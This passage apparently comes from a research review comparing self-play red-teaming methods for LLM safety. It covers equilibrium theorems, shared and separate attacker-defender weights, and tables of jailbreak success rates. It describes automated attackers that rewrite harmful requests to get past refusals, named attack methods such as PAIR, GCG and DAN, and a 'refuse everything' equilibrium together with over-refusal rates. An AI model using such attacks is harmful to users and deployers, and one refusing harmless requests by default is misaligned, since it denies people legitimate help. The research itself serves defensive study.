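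With these settings, the second term dominates at first. In a pool of 80 items, it is 2.96 for an item the program has never replayed and 2.09 for one it has replayed once. The first term can only be 0.75 or 1, because items with higher rewards have left the pool. The program therefore replays every item twice before replaying any a third time, however hard the items are.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained defenders against six kinds of attack, with harmful goals that they had kept out of training. Averaged over the six, the attack success rates were as follows, in per cent of attacks:

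| Model | No defence | Full method | Replay chosen at random | No replay | Two separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Mistral 3 8B | 74.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 81.3 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 11.3 |

Self-play without replay produces most of the fall in the rates. Replay lowers them further on every model, but the priority rule helps less consistently, and on Mistral random replay did slightly better than prioritized replay against three of the six attacks. Two separate networks gave worse results than one shared network, contrary to what Paulus and colleagues' objection would suggest. The Vicuna figures are less certain because Wang and colleagues report the full method's result for one attack as 10.1% in one table and 5.1% in another. With the lower figure, the average would be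 5.7%.

These rates may overstate how well the method works, since the judge scored the test answers by the same protocol that had supplied the reward. Wang and colleagues compared Safety Self-Play with nine other defences, but they didn't train the same model by reinforcement learning on a stored set of attacks. That comparison would have shown how much the learning attacker contributed.

They also plotted both players' rewards during training. Without replay, the two curves mirrored each other around 0.5. With replay, both tended to rise, which they interpreted as both roles improving. But on any single exchange, one reward can rise only if the other falls, so both averages can rise only if they cover different exchanges, such as replayed goals for the attacker and replayed attacks for the defender. The curves suggest that the network was succeeding on cases it had previously failed, but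 they are weaker evidence that it was improving at both roles on new cases.

After self-play on Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker succeeded in 84.5% of attempts against Qwen3-8B, 59.0% against GPT-4o and 31.5% against Claude 3.5. An attacker that trains only against its own copy can therefore find weaknesses that other companies' models share, at least those of that generation.

Over-refusal is harder to assess. The objective does nothing to discourage it, because every training goal is harmful. On the OR-Bench test, the trained models refused 24 to 25% of safe requests, compared with 28 to 36% for models trained with four other defences. Wang and colleagues give no figure for the untrained models, so the effect of Safety Self-Play itself is unknown. General ability also declined, with all three models scoring lower on all six tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from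 79.5% to 72.6% on MMLU, whereas Self-RedTeam left the same model's score almost unchanged.

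## What does an equilibrium of the game guarantee?

Liu and colleagues justify self-play with a theorem about the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If training reached such an equilibrium, the defender would respond safely to every possible prompt. Training on a stored set of attacks offers no such guarantee.

### The theorem and its proof

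The theorem concerns a simplified version of the game. The attacker sends a prompt a, the defender gives an answer y, and the judge assigns a reward r(a, y) between −1 and 1. The defender tries to make r large and the attacker tries to make it small, so the game is zero-sum. The rewards follow three rules:

- An unsafe answer earns −1.
- A safe answer earns 0 or more, depending on its quality.
- A refusal earns 0, whatever the prompt.

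Let V(π_A, π_D) be the defender's average reward when the players follow policies π_A and π_D. Suppose (π_A*, π_D*) is an equilibrium but some prompt a₀ gets an unsafe answer.

1. An attacker that sent a₀ every time would hold the defender to −1.
2. At an equilibrium, the attacker can't gain by switching to that strategy. Its current strategy must therefore do at least as well, so V(π_A*, π_D*) ≤ −1.
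3. A defender that refused everything would earn 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender would gain by switching to refusal, so the pair was not an equilibrium after all.

The proof requires only an attacker that can send any prompt and a defender that can always fall back on a safe reply. The players need not be copies of one model, so the proof would also hold for an attacker from another company. Liu and colleagues say that fixing either player removes the guarantee, because the players can then no longer reach an equilibrium by adapting. Their argument is a reason to prefer an opponent that learns, whether or not it is a copy of the defender.

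### What the proof assumes

Liu and colleagues state in an appendix that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Confirming that two policies form an equilibrium would be as hard as the original problem, since it would require showing that no prompt lowers the defender's reward. Even if the attacker has stopped improving, there may be a better attack it hasn't found.

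A near-equilibrium also gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. Suppose neither player could gain more than ε on average by changing strategy. The defender's average reward is then at least −ε overall and at least −2ε on any single prompt. If the best possible reward for a prompt is 0, the defender answers it unsafely at most 2ε of the time, or 10% when ε is 0.05. But ε must bound the attacker's gain from every possible attack, including those the trained attacker would never write.

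The defender's win rate on harmlessness settles near 100%, which Liu and colleagues cite as a sign that training moves towards the equilibrium. That rate measures success only against the attacker in training. After self-play alone, Qwen2.5-7B still failed on nearly a third of the disguised requests in the outside test. An attacker that sent only those requests would have won every time, so this defender was far from an equilibrium.

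The theorem also relies on the judge to classify answers as safe or unsafe. If the judge labels a harmful answer safe, a defender can keep giving that answer at equilibrium.

Self-RedTeam's practical rewards don't follow the rule that a refusal earns 0. They give +2 for refusing a harmful request and 0 only for refusing a harmless one. This alone doesn't invalidate the proof, which needs only that a refusal never earns less than 0. A more serious difference is that a harmful answer to a request labelled harmless also earns 0, because it loses 1 for harm and gains 1 for not refusing. A reward of 0 therefore no longer shows that an answer was safe.

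Liu and colleagues treat the parts of the practical rewards that aren't zero-sum, those for format and for keeping the seed's intent, as limits on the policies each player may use. One limit is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They say the theorem then applies "verbatim", but step 3 of the proof uses a defender that refuses everything, which this limit forbids. The conclusion still holds if the proof instead uses a defender that refuses only the harmful prompts that were working and gives safe answers to the harmless ones. The defender still gains by switching to this policy, and it stays within the limits. In training, the limits are only penalties of finite size, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves some approximation error.

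### Why learning can go in circles

A game can have an equilibrium that learning never reaches. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time. Suppose two copies of a player both start with rock. In each later round, each copy picks the move that would have earned the most against all its opponent's earlier moves, a rule called fictitious play. Both switch to paper, and after two rounds of paper, scissors would have done equally well. If ties go to the new move, the copies play rock once, paper twice and scissors three times, and from then on they play each move three times in turn. Each copy's moves add up as follows:

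| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 15 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 150 | 49 | 50 | 51 |

The shares approach one third each, so the average strategy converges to the equilibrium. The current strategy doesn't, because both copies make one predictable move in every round, and an opponent that knew the pattern would always win.

*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation, in which both players start with the same strategy and learn by the same rule. For a family of games that generalise rock-paper-scissors, it proves that the gap between the average strategy and equilibrium shrinks as 1/√T after T rounds, so halving the gap takes about four times as many rounds. Robinson's 1951 proof covers fictitious play in every two-player zero-sum game, but its bound shrinks only as T^(−1/(2n−2))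 when each player has n strategies. With ten strategies, halving that bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. Play may converge faster than the bound, but the bound weakens as n grows, and a language model has vastly more than ten possible outputs.

More cautious learners can cycle too. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyses players that favour strategies with good past results but are subject to a penalty that usually encourages them to keep trying the others. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, almost every course of play keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. Their play can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium without randomness.

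Mertikopoulos and colleagues assume that players adjust continuously, but the outcome can be worse when players adjust in separate steps. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) describes a result by Bailey and Piliouras about multiplicative weights, a common rule that makes a strategy more probable the better it has performed. Under this rule, the players' current strategies move away from such an equilibrium, even though their strategies averaged over time approach it.

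The convergence results describe an average over all the earlier versions of a model, but a developer normally deploys the version from the end of training. Paulus and colleagues instead return a running average of each model's weights. But a network with averaged weights doesn't generally behave like a random choice among the earlier networks, so the convergence results don't cover it either.

Unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, the defender sees its opponent's move, the prompt, before it answers. It can therefore learn to refuse one kind of attack without becoming weaker against another, whereas every move in rock-paper-scissors loses to some other move. Training can still cycle if the model forgets how to handle old attacks. Safety Self-Play replays past failures to prevent this forgetting.

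### Refusing everything can also be an equilibrium

Even an exact equilibrium may produce a useless model. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that the theorem's simplified game has an equilibrium in which the defender refuses every prompt. Suppose a refusal earns 0, a harmful answer earns −1, and a helpful answer to a harmless prompt earns +1. The defender's average reward then depends on which prompts it receives:

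| Defender's strategy | Only malicious prompts | Half malicious, half harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse malicious prompts, answer harmless ones | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answer everything | −1 | 0 |

La Malfa and colleagues call a defender that can tell malicious prompts from benign ones an oracle. If the attacker sends only malicious prompts, a defender that refuses everything earns as much as the oracle. No other defence earns more than 0, and no attack can push either of these defenders below 0, so pairing this attacker with either defender is an equilibrium.

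They present the two equilibria as giving the defender its lowest and highest possible payoffs, but its payoff is 0 in both. The payoffs must be equal because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Mertikopoulos and colleagues restate, a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. The two defenders differ only in how they would treat harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends, so their rewards in play can't be used to tell a useful model from a useless one.

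Self-RedTeam addresses this objection by using harmless seeds for half the prompts. A defender still earns 0 by refusing everything, but it would earn 0.5 by telling harmful and harmless prompts apart, so refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium. La Malfa and colleagues use the same even split in their experiments, but in their analysis the attacker chooses its prompts freely.

The size of the harmless share matters because real defenders make mistakes. Suppose a defender misjudges either kind of prompt with probability e, and a share h of the prompts is harmless. Its average reward is

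h(1 − e) − (1 − h)e = h − e

The defender does better than refusing everything only if its error rate, e, is smaller than the share of prompts that are harmless, h. If half the prompts are harmless, it only has to do better than guessing. If just 10% were harmless, a defender with a 15% error rate would get a higher reward by refusing everything.

The practical rewards would remove the refuse-everything equilibrium even if the attacker could choose its prompts freely. Against a defender that refuses everything, the attacker would do best to send harmless prompts, and the defender would then gain by answering them. The best response to any prompt earns the defender +2 in this game, so the defender earns +2 in every equilibrium. If it earned less on some prompt, the attacker would gain by sending that prompt. An equilibrium defender must therefore refuse every request that the judge labels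 harmful and safely answer every other one. This also rules out the harmful answers that earn 0. La Malfa and colleagues' objection therefore holds for the game in the theorem but not for the zero-sum part of the game that Liu and colleagues train on.

### A best response to every prompt

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), whose method *MAGIC* trains a separate attacker and defender, point out another gap in the theorem. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the theorem guarantees safety only on average.

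Suppose a helpful answer to some harmless prompt earns the defender +1, a harmful answer earns −1, and the defender gives each half the time, for an average of 0. If the attacker already keeps the defender's average at 0 with other prompts, it gains nothing by sending this one. The two players can therefore be at an equilibrium even though the defender would answer this prompt unsafely half the time. This can't happen with a malicious prompt in the simplified game, because no answer to it earns more than 0. Any harmful answer would bring the average below 0, so the defender averages 0 only if every answer is safe.

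Wen and colleagues close the gap with a stricter standard, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which game theorists use when players move in turn. It has two conditions:

1. For every possible prompt, whether or not the attacker ever sends it, the defender's policy earns the highest average reward available.
2. Given that defender, the attacker's policy earns the highest average reward available to it.

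If every prompt has a refusal or other fallback that earns a reward of at least 0, then every answer the defender might give at a subgame-perfect equilibrium also earns at least 0. At this equilibrium, the defender maximizes its average reward on each prompt. Sometimes giving a worse answer would lower that average, so the defender gives only answers with the highest reward, and these earn at least as much as the fallback.

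A defender that refuses everything also fails this standard. Refusing a harmless prompt earns 0, while a helpful answer would earn +1, so refusal isn't a best response to that prompt even if the attacker never sends it.

But training cannot directly enforce this standard. Wen and colleagues concede that computing an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is "generally intractable" for language models, and they approximate it by alternately updating the attacker and defender. During its turn, the defender learns only from the prompts that the attacker writes. Its answers to all other prompts, including those in any blind spot the attacker never finds, depend on how well it generalises.

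### Does one player's loss have to be the other's gain?

Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum form. They want the defender to deflect harmful requests, meaning that it offers safe information on a related subject, and to comply with harmless ones. Their judge compares two answers and picks the one that does this better. In a zero-sum version, the attacker would win whenever the defender did badly by this measure. For a harmful request, the rewards would compare as follows:

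| Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | High | Low | Low |
| Gibberish | Low | High | Low |
| The harmful content | Low | High | High |

Paulus and colleagues argue that the zero-sum attacker would confuse the defender into producing nonsense because that is easy. The defender would then get little practice against attempts to obtain harmful content. They instead swap the two standards for the attacker, rewarding it when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Nonsense does neither, so provoking it earns the attacker no reward.

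This argument is weaker against Self-RedTeam. Its judge would probably label gibberish in reply to a harmful request as harmless but not a refusal, which gives both players 0. That is better for the attacker than a refusal, which gives it −2, but worse than obtaining the harmful content, which gives it 2.

Paulus and colleagues also prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium. Each player's objective includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from its starting model. Because the defender sees the prompt before it answers, it has one best policy for each prompt x, whatever the attacker does:

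π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β )

Here π_ref is the starting model and R is the defender's reward. Once the defender's policy is fixed, the attacker's objective also has a single best solution.

The penalty that makes the equilibrium unique also weakens its guarantee. Under this formula, any answer the starting model might give keeps some probability. For example, suppose the starting model answers a certain prompt harmfully 99% of the time and refuses otherwise, and the reward is −1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal. At β = 0.1, the value Paulus and colleagues use, the equilibrium defender still answers harmfully about 0.45% of the time. Self-RedTeam also penalises movement away from the starting model, so an optimum of its full objective would not be perfectly safe either.

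Robinson's guarantee that average play converges also doesn't cover games that aren't zero-sum. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes a three-move game by Shapley that resembles rock-paper-scissors and has a single equilibrium. Under fictitious play, the players' average strategies spiral away from that equilibrium and settle into a six-step cycle. In theory, the game of Paulus and colleagues avoids this problem, because the defender's best policy doesn't depend on the attacker. But their proof assumes that training can set the defender's probabilities for each prompt separately. In a neural network, an update that improves the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others.

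## Does sharing weights weaken the attacker?

When attacker and defender share weights, the attacker changes every time the defender learns. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the attacker, because a network trained in both roles gradually comes to agree with itself and its attacks no longer challenge its defence. They call this self-consistency. Their argument that refusing everything can be an equilibrium is a separate objection.

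### The self-consistency argument

La Malfa and colleagues expect the attacker's and defender's updates to conflict because they change the same weights. If the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe answer more probable and the attack less probable, so the network moves away from attacks it can already handle. If the attack succeeds, training makes the attack more probable and the harmful answer less probable. They expect these changes to leave the network in a "stagnant middle ground", with both roles compromised.

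Attack training makes an attacker less likely to repeat an attack that failed, even if it has its own weights, and developers want this. When the attacker and defender share weights, an update meant to improve the defender's answers can also change the attacks that the network would write, and an update meant to improve the attacks can change the answers.

The size of the side effect depends on how much of what the network learns under one role instruction carries over to the other, which researchers have to measure. La Malfa and colleagues leave the instructions out of their notation and write both players as the same policy. But if training could change the network's policy under one instruction without affecting its policy under the other, there would be no side effect.

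Paulus and colleagues also worry that an attacker with the defender's weights may become too safe to write hard attacks. They make the opposite argument too, that a network able to write harmful attacks on instruction "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. "Necessarily" is too strong, because a network can behave differently under different instructions, and shared-weight defenders do become safer in tests. But the attacking skill stays in the released model's weights, and a user might be able to bring it out. If the attacker and defender have separate weights, the developer can release only the defender.

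### What sharing changes in a single update

A short calculation shows when the side effect matters. La Malfa and colleagues don't give it, but it uses their setup. As before, V is the defender's average reward in a zero-sum game, so the attacker's is −V. Each role has a gradient computed on its own text:

g_D = E[ r ∇ log π_θ(y | a, I_D) ]

g_A = −E[ r ∇ log π_θ(a | s, I_A) ]

Here r is the defender's reward for one exchange, E is the average over exchanges, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights θ. Moving the weights along g_D raises V by improving the answers, while moving them along g_A lowers V by improving the attacks. V depends on both the answers and the attacks, so its full gradient is g_D − g_A.

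A small step changes V by approximately the dot product of this full gradient with the step. Suppose only the defender updates, with step size η. The change in V is then

- with shared weights, η(‖g_D‖² − g_A·g_D)
- with separate weights, η‖g_D‖²

Here ‖g_D‖ is the length of g_D, and the dot product g_A·g_D is positive when the two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. The first term is the gain from better answers, and the second comes from the change in the attacks. If the directions conflict, the second term increases V because the defender's update has also weakened the attacker, as La Malfa and colleagues fear. The defender then seems to improve by more than its answers have.

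In practice, both roles usually update together. With shared weights, the step is then η(g_D + g_A), and V changes by

η(g_D − g_A)·(g_D + g_A) = η(‖g_D‖² − ‖g_A‖²)

The two cross terms cancel, so the result is the same as with separate weights, which produce no cross terms. To first order, then, the players' score against each other after a joint step can't show any harm from sharing weights.

The harm can appear even against opponents that haven't changed. Against a copy of the attacker saved before the step, the updated defender gains η(‖g_D‖² + g_A·g_D) with shared weights and η‖g_D‖² with separate ones. For the updated attacker against a saved defender, ‖g_A‖² replaces ‖g_D‖² in both expressions.

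Take g_D = (1, 0) and g_A = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Changing g_A to (−0.6, 0.8) makes the dot product −0.6. In units of η, the changes are as follows:

| Change | Separate weights | Shared, directions agree (0.6) | Shared, directions conflict (−0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V after a defender-only step | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| V after a joint step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender's gain against the saved attacker, joint step | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
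| Attacker's gain against the saved defender, joint step | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Sharing weights helps both players when the directions agree. When the directions conflict, each player gains less than half of what it would with separate weights, yet the score between them stays at 0. The right test is therefore cross-play, in which each player plays opponents from other training runs.

The equations in La Malfa and colleagues' paper don't quite support its conclusion. The paper defines the players' objectives as V and −V, both functions of the same weights. The gradients of V and −V always sum to zero, but the sum in the paper is g_D + g_A, which usually isn't zero. That sum does describe real training, because the program treats one role as fixed when it computes the other's update. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), which trains one model as both players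 of a language game, makes this step explicit. A frozen copy of the model plays the games, and the attacker's update treats the copy's defence as fixed.

The same mistake affects their measure of coupling, the dot product of the two objectives' gradients. They say that when these gradients are aligned, improving the defender also raises the attacker's objective. But if the objectives are exact negatives, the dot product is −‖∇V‖², which is never positive, so the gradients can't be aligned. Using g_D and g_A instead fixes the argument, but sharing weights then does harm only if their dot product is negative.

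### How strong the conflict is

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, measured this conflict. The team had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B play both roles in conversations based on 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests, and computed each role's update from every conversation. They report the cosine between the two updates (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths), which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

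For harmful requests, the two updates conflicted slightly. The average cosine between them was −0.00998, and the cosine was negative in 66% of conversations, compared with 50% for unrelated updates. Applying both updates to the same weights reduced the squared length of their sum by 0.9% on average.

Their controls help explain where the conflict comes from. When they paired the attacker's update from one conversation with the defender's update from another, the average cosine was +0.00095, so the conflict arises between the two sides of the same conversation. When they ignored the rewards and updated each role only to make its own text more probable, the cosine rose to +0.05935. The skills of writing attacks and answering them therefore overlap slightly, and the opposing rewards turn this overlap into conflict. When each role had its own weights, the cosine was −0.00012, which they could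 not distinguish from zero.

If the two updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.01 reduces each player's gain per step by 1% in the calculation above. The reduction over a whole run would also be about 1% if the cosine stayed the same. Combining many conversations in one update probably wouldn't make the conflict worse. Mismatched pairs of updates show no conflict, and a batch of 100 conversations contains 9,900 of them and only 100 matched pairs.

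The figure depends on how the reward is assigned. The team's training program spreads the reward over the turns of a conversation. When the reward came only at the end, the cosine was −0.05685, nearly six times larger in magnitude. Self-RedTeam's exchanges have a single turn and a single reward, so the larger figure may be a better guide to that method, but it still implies a loss of only about 6%. These measurements come from a model that had never trained with shared weights, and the conflict could grow during such training.

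### Separate adapters on a frozen model

Researchers have proposed several ways to separate the players, and not all of them keep a shared initialisation:

| Method | What each player trains | Shared initialisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | The same network as its opponent | Yes, and the weights stay shared |
| Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play | Its own small adapter on a frozen common model | Yes |
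| AdvGame with Qwen2.5-7B | Its own network | Yes |
| AdvGame with Llama 3.1 8B | Its own network | No, the attacker starts from a version without refusals |
| MAGIC | Its own network | No, the attacker first trains on a collection of attacks |

La Malfa and colleagues' own remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the starting model and gives the attacker and defender separate low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Each adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and training changes only the thinner matrices. An update to one adapter can't alter the other, although each player still influences the other through the exchanges they train on.

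The method takes little compute. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest adapters added about 250 million weights, roughly 2% of the model, and a full run took five hours on three GPUs. But some runs collapsed into nonsense, such as long rows of exclamation marks.

La Malfa and colleagues adapted Self-RedTeam's code for this method and kept its judge. They then tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 deciding whether each answer gave substantial harmful help. The attack success rates, in per cent of requests, were as follows:

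| Attacker | Defender | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Untrained model | 18 | 9 |
| Separate adapter | Untrained model | 35 | 24 |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate adapter | 6 | 6 |
| Separate adapter | Self-RedTeam | 17 | 18 |

They put their attackers' advantage at around 15 percentage points against the untrained model and 10 in cross-play. With 100 requests, each gap is about two and a half to three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

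The first two rows are good evidence that these separate attackers were stronger, because both kinds of attacker faced the same defender. The cross-play rows are harder to interpret because both players differ between them. La Malfa and colleagues conclude from them that the shared-weight defender is "markedly more permissive", but that defender also faced the stronger attacker. A rough correction is to compare each attacker's success with its success against the untrained model. The adapter defender reduced the Self-RedTeam attacker's success by two thirds at 3B and one third at 7B. Self-RedTeam's defender reduced the adapter attacker's success by about half at 3B and one quarter at 7B. This comparison slightly favours the adapter defender.

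The attackers may have become stronger for reasons other than separate weights. The conflict between roles, at 1 to 6% per step, seems too small to halve an attacker's success rate. Self-RedTeam also retrains the whole network, whereas the new method trains only small adapters, which can affect the result even without any conflict. The adapter attackers also wrote much longer attacks, averaging 233 tokens at 3B compared with 59 for Self-RedTeam, and 251 compared with 90 at 7B. La Malfa and colleagues identify length and varied vocabulary as the key factors in their attackers' success. Training a single adapter in both roles would show how much separation contributes.

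On standard safety tests, the adapter defender's advantage over Self-RedTeam disappears as the models get larger. La Malfa and colleagues ran seven tests of harmful requests at each size. The adapter defender did better on all seven at 3B. At 7B, each method won three and they tied on one. At 14B, Self-RedTeam won five. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the adapter defender gave harmful answers to 72.1% at 3B and 70.6% at 14B, while Self-RedTeam's rate fell from 88.5% to 66.1%.

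Average accuracy on five reasoning tests follows a similar pattern. At 3B, it fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with Self-RedTeam but only to 73.8% with adapters. At 14B, neither method lowered it. A weakened attacker wouldn't explain why a model gets worse at mathematics, but retraining all the weights of a small model might. La Malfa and colleagues also suggest this explanation, which they call catastrophic forgetting. Some of the adapters' advantage at 3B may therefore come from leaving the original weights unchanged.

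Separate adapters also don't guarantee a varied attacker. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, each player has its own adapter, and the players alternate every ten steps. The developers keep the version of the defender from when the attacker's reward levels off, warning that the defender may later overfit to the attacker's narrow set of strategies.

### Two networks that take turns

MAGIC, a method from Wen and colleagues, gives each player its own full network and trains the attacker before the game begins. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B usually refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they fine-tuned the attacker on 8,800 disguised versions of 440 harmful requests. These covered 20 rewriting strategies and came with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The training data also included 20,000 harmless requests that another model had rewritten to look suspicious. The attacker therefore starts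 the game with training on outside data that the defender has not had.

The players then take turns on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless seeds. During the defender's turn, the frozen attacker writes one attack for each seed, and the defender samples a group of answers to it. During the attacker's turn, the attacker samples a group of attacks, and the frozen defender answers each one. The program normalises rewards within each group, so it compares each output only with others from the same input. Unlike Self-RedTeam's defender, MAGIC's doesn't write private reasoning, because Wen and colleagues found that requiring it reduced general ability.

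They compared MAGIC with published Self-RedTeam models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

| Test | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, disguised requests in WildGuardTest | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Harmful answers, disguised requests in WildJailbreak | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| Harmful requests that succeed with PAIR, an attack that adapts to the answers | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
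| Harmful requests that succeed with AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated attack | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 |
| Harmless but suspicious requests answered | 99.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 |

MAGIC is ahead on every safety measure here, but its lead is much smaller against the automated attacks. One reason may be that Qwen3Guard, the classifier that supplied MAGIC's training reward, also scored the first two tests, while GPT-4o scored the automated attacks. Self-RedTeam had trained with a different classifier. At 14B, MAGIC answered fewer of the harmless requests that looked suspicious (94.4%, compared with 99.2% for Self-RedTeam) and won fewer of the AlpacaEval 2 comparisons (31.0%, compared with 42.5%).

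The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate weights either, because MAGIC also changes the attacker's preparation, the judge and the training algorithm. The preparation matters, because a variant whose attacker began as the plain base model produced a more cautious defender. That defender gave harmful answers to 8.0% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 19.8% for the full method, but it also answered fewer of the harmless requests that looked suspicious (87.6%, compared with 96.8%).

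Wen and colleagues also matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training, using 320 harmful requests. This resembles the saved-copy test in the calculation above. The attacker grew stronger early in training, but further gains became harder as the defender adapted. Running the same test on a shared-weight model would show whether its attacker stops improving sooner.

### Joint training with preferences

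AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, updates two networks together and replaces numerical scores with choices between pairs. Paulus and colleagues argue that a judging model is better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one consistently. Each seed goes through the following steps:

1. The attacker writes two versions of the request, and a judge rejects any that change the seed's meaning.
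2. The defender writes two answers to each remaining version.
3. A judge picks the better answer in each pair. It sees the original seed but not the attacker's version, which gives the attacker fewer ways to fool it.
4. If both versions remain, the judge compares the better answer to each and picks the version that served the attacker's purpose best. If only one version remains, it wins automatically.

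Both networks learn from these choices through direct preference optimisation. For the defender, the loss on a request x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l is

−log σ( β log [ π_θ(y_w | x) π_ref(y_l | x) / ( π_ref(y_w | x) π_θ(y_l | x) ) ] )

σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and π_ref is the starting model. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. A running average of each network's weights generates the training exchanges, so a sudden change in one player affects the other more gradually.

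Paulus and colleagues also trained a version that uses numerical scores, which they describe as the closest to Self-RedTeam. By their account, the main differences that remain are the separate weights and the rewards that aren't zero-sum. This version helps to separate the effect of preferences from the other changes. For Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

| Test | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame, scores | AdvGame, preferences |
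|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, disguised requests in WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 22.3 | 8.5 |
| Harmful answers, plain requests in HarmBench | 11.9 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| Success of PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| Success of GCG, a search for unreadable strings | 61.6 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 25.3 |
| Harmless but suspicious requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 |

Much of AdvGame's advantage on disguised requests comes from training on preferences instead of numerical scores. When trained on scores, its separate networks still did better than Self-RedTeam on disguised requests and against PAIR, but worse on plain requests and against GCG. GCG attacks with unreadable strings, which Paulus and colleagues don't aim to resist because they think a separate filter should catch them. AdvGame also used much more compute, training for up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with two to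 four hours on four GPUs for Self-RedTeam.

The Llama results are less favourable to AdvGame. When AdvGame used preferences, its model answered 69.9% of the harmless requests that look suspicious, down from 98.8% before training, while Self-RedTeam answered 72.8%. On DAN, a collection of attacks found in public use, AdvGame gave harmful answers to 42.0% and Self-RedTeam to 32.3%.

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame's attacker against Self-RedTeam's defender but didn't test Self-RedTeam's attacker against AdvGame's defender, so their results don't show which method produces the stronger attacker. Given ten attempts at each request, AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, 40.9% against Self-RedTeam's defender and 11.3% against AdvGame's own defender. The last figure is low partly because that defender had trained against this attacker.

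The three remedies can be meaningfully compared only within one paper, because results for the same method vary between papers by as much as many methods differ from each other. Self-RedTeam's version of Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 41.1% of disguised requests from WildJailbreak in Paulus and colleagues' test, 44.2% in Wen and colleagues' and 72.6% in La Malfa and colleagues'.

### Results that favour shared weights

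Self-RedTeam lowered the rate of harmful answers to WildJailbreak's disguised requests in all three comparisons, even though the researchers who ran them were proposing rival methods. Its attacker must therefore have given the defender useful training. La Malfa and colleagues also accept that sharing weights improves stability and performance, and their 14B results support this.

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, in which Safety Self-Play produced a safer defender with one shared network than with two separate ones. If sharing badly weakened the attacker, the shared network's defender should have been less safe. The small overlap between the skills of attacking and answering may help explain this result, because a shared network can use what it learns about attacks to recognise them. Their figures cover only the defenders, so the separate attackers may still have been stronger,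 but any extra strength didn't make the defenders trained against them safer.

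## Does a learning opponent make a model more robust than a fixed one?

Liu and colleagues trained the same models either through self-play or on a fixed set of requests. The defenders trained through self-play usually gave fewer harmful answers. The difference was smaller when both defenders also got fine-tuning to keep them good at conversation, and on some tests it disappeared. The two kinds of training also differ in ways other than whether the opponent learns.

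### The main comparison

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, in per cent. "Fixed" is the Defender-Only baseline. The first four rows give the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, so lower is better. In the last three rows, higher is better.

| Test | Untrained | Fixed | Self-play | Fixed, with fine-tuning | Self-play, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
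| Disguised requests in WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Disguised requests in WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 51.4 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Ready-made attacks in HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN, attacks found in public use | 21.7 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
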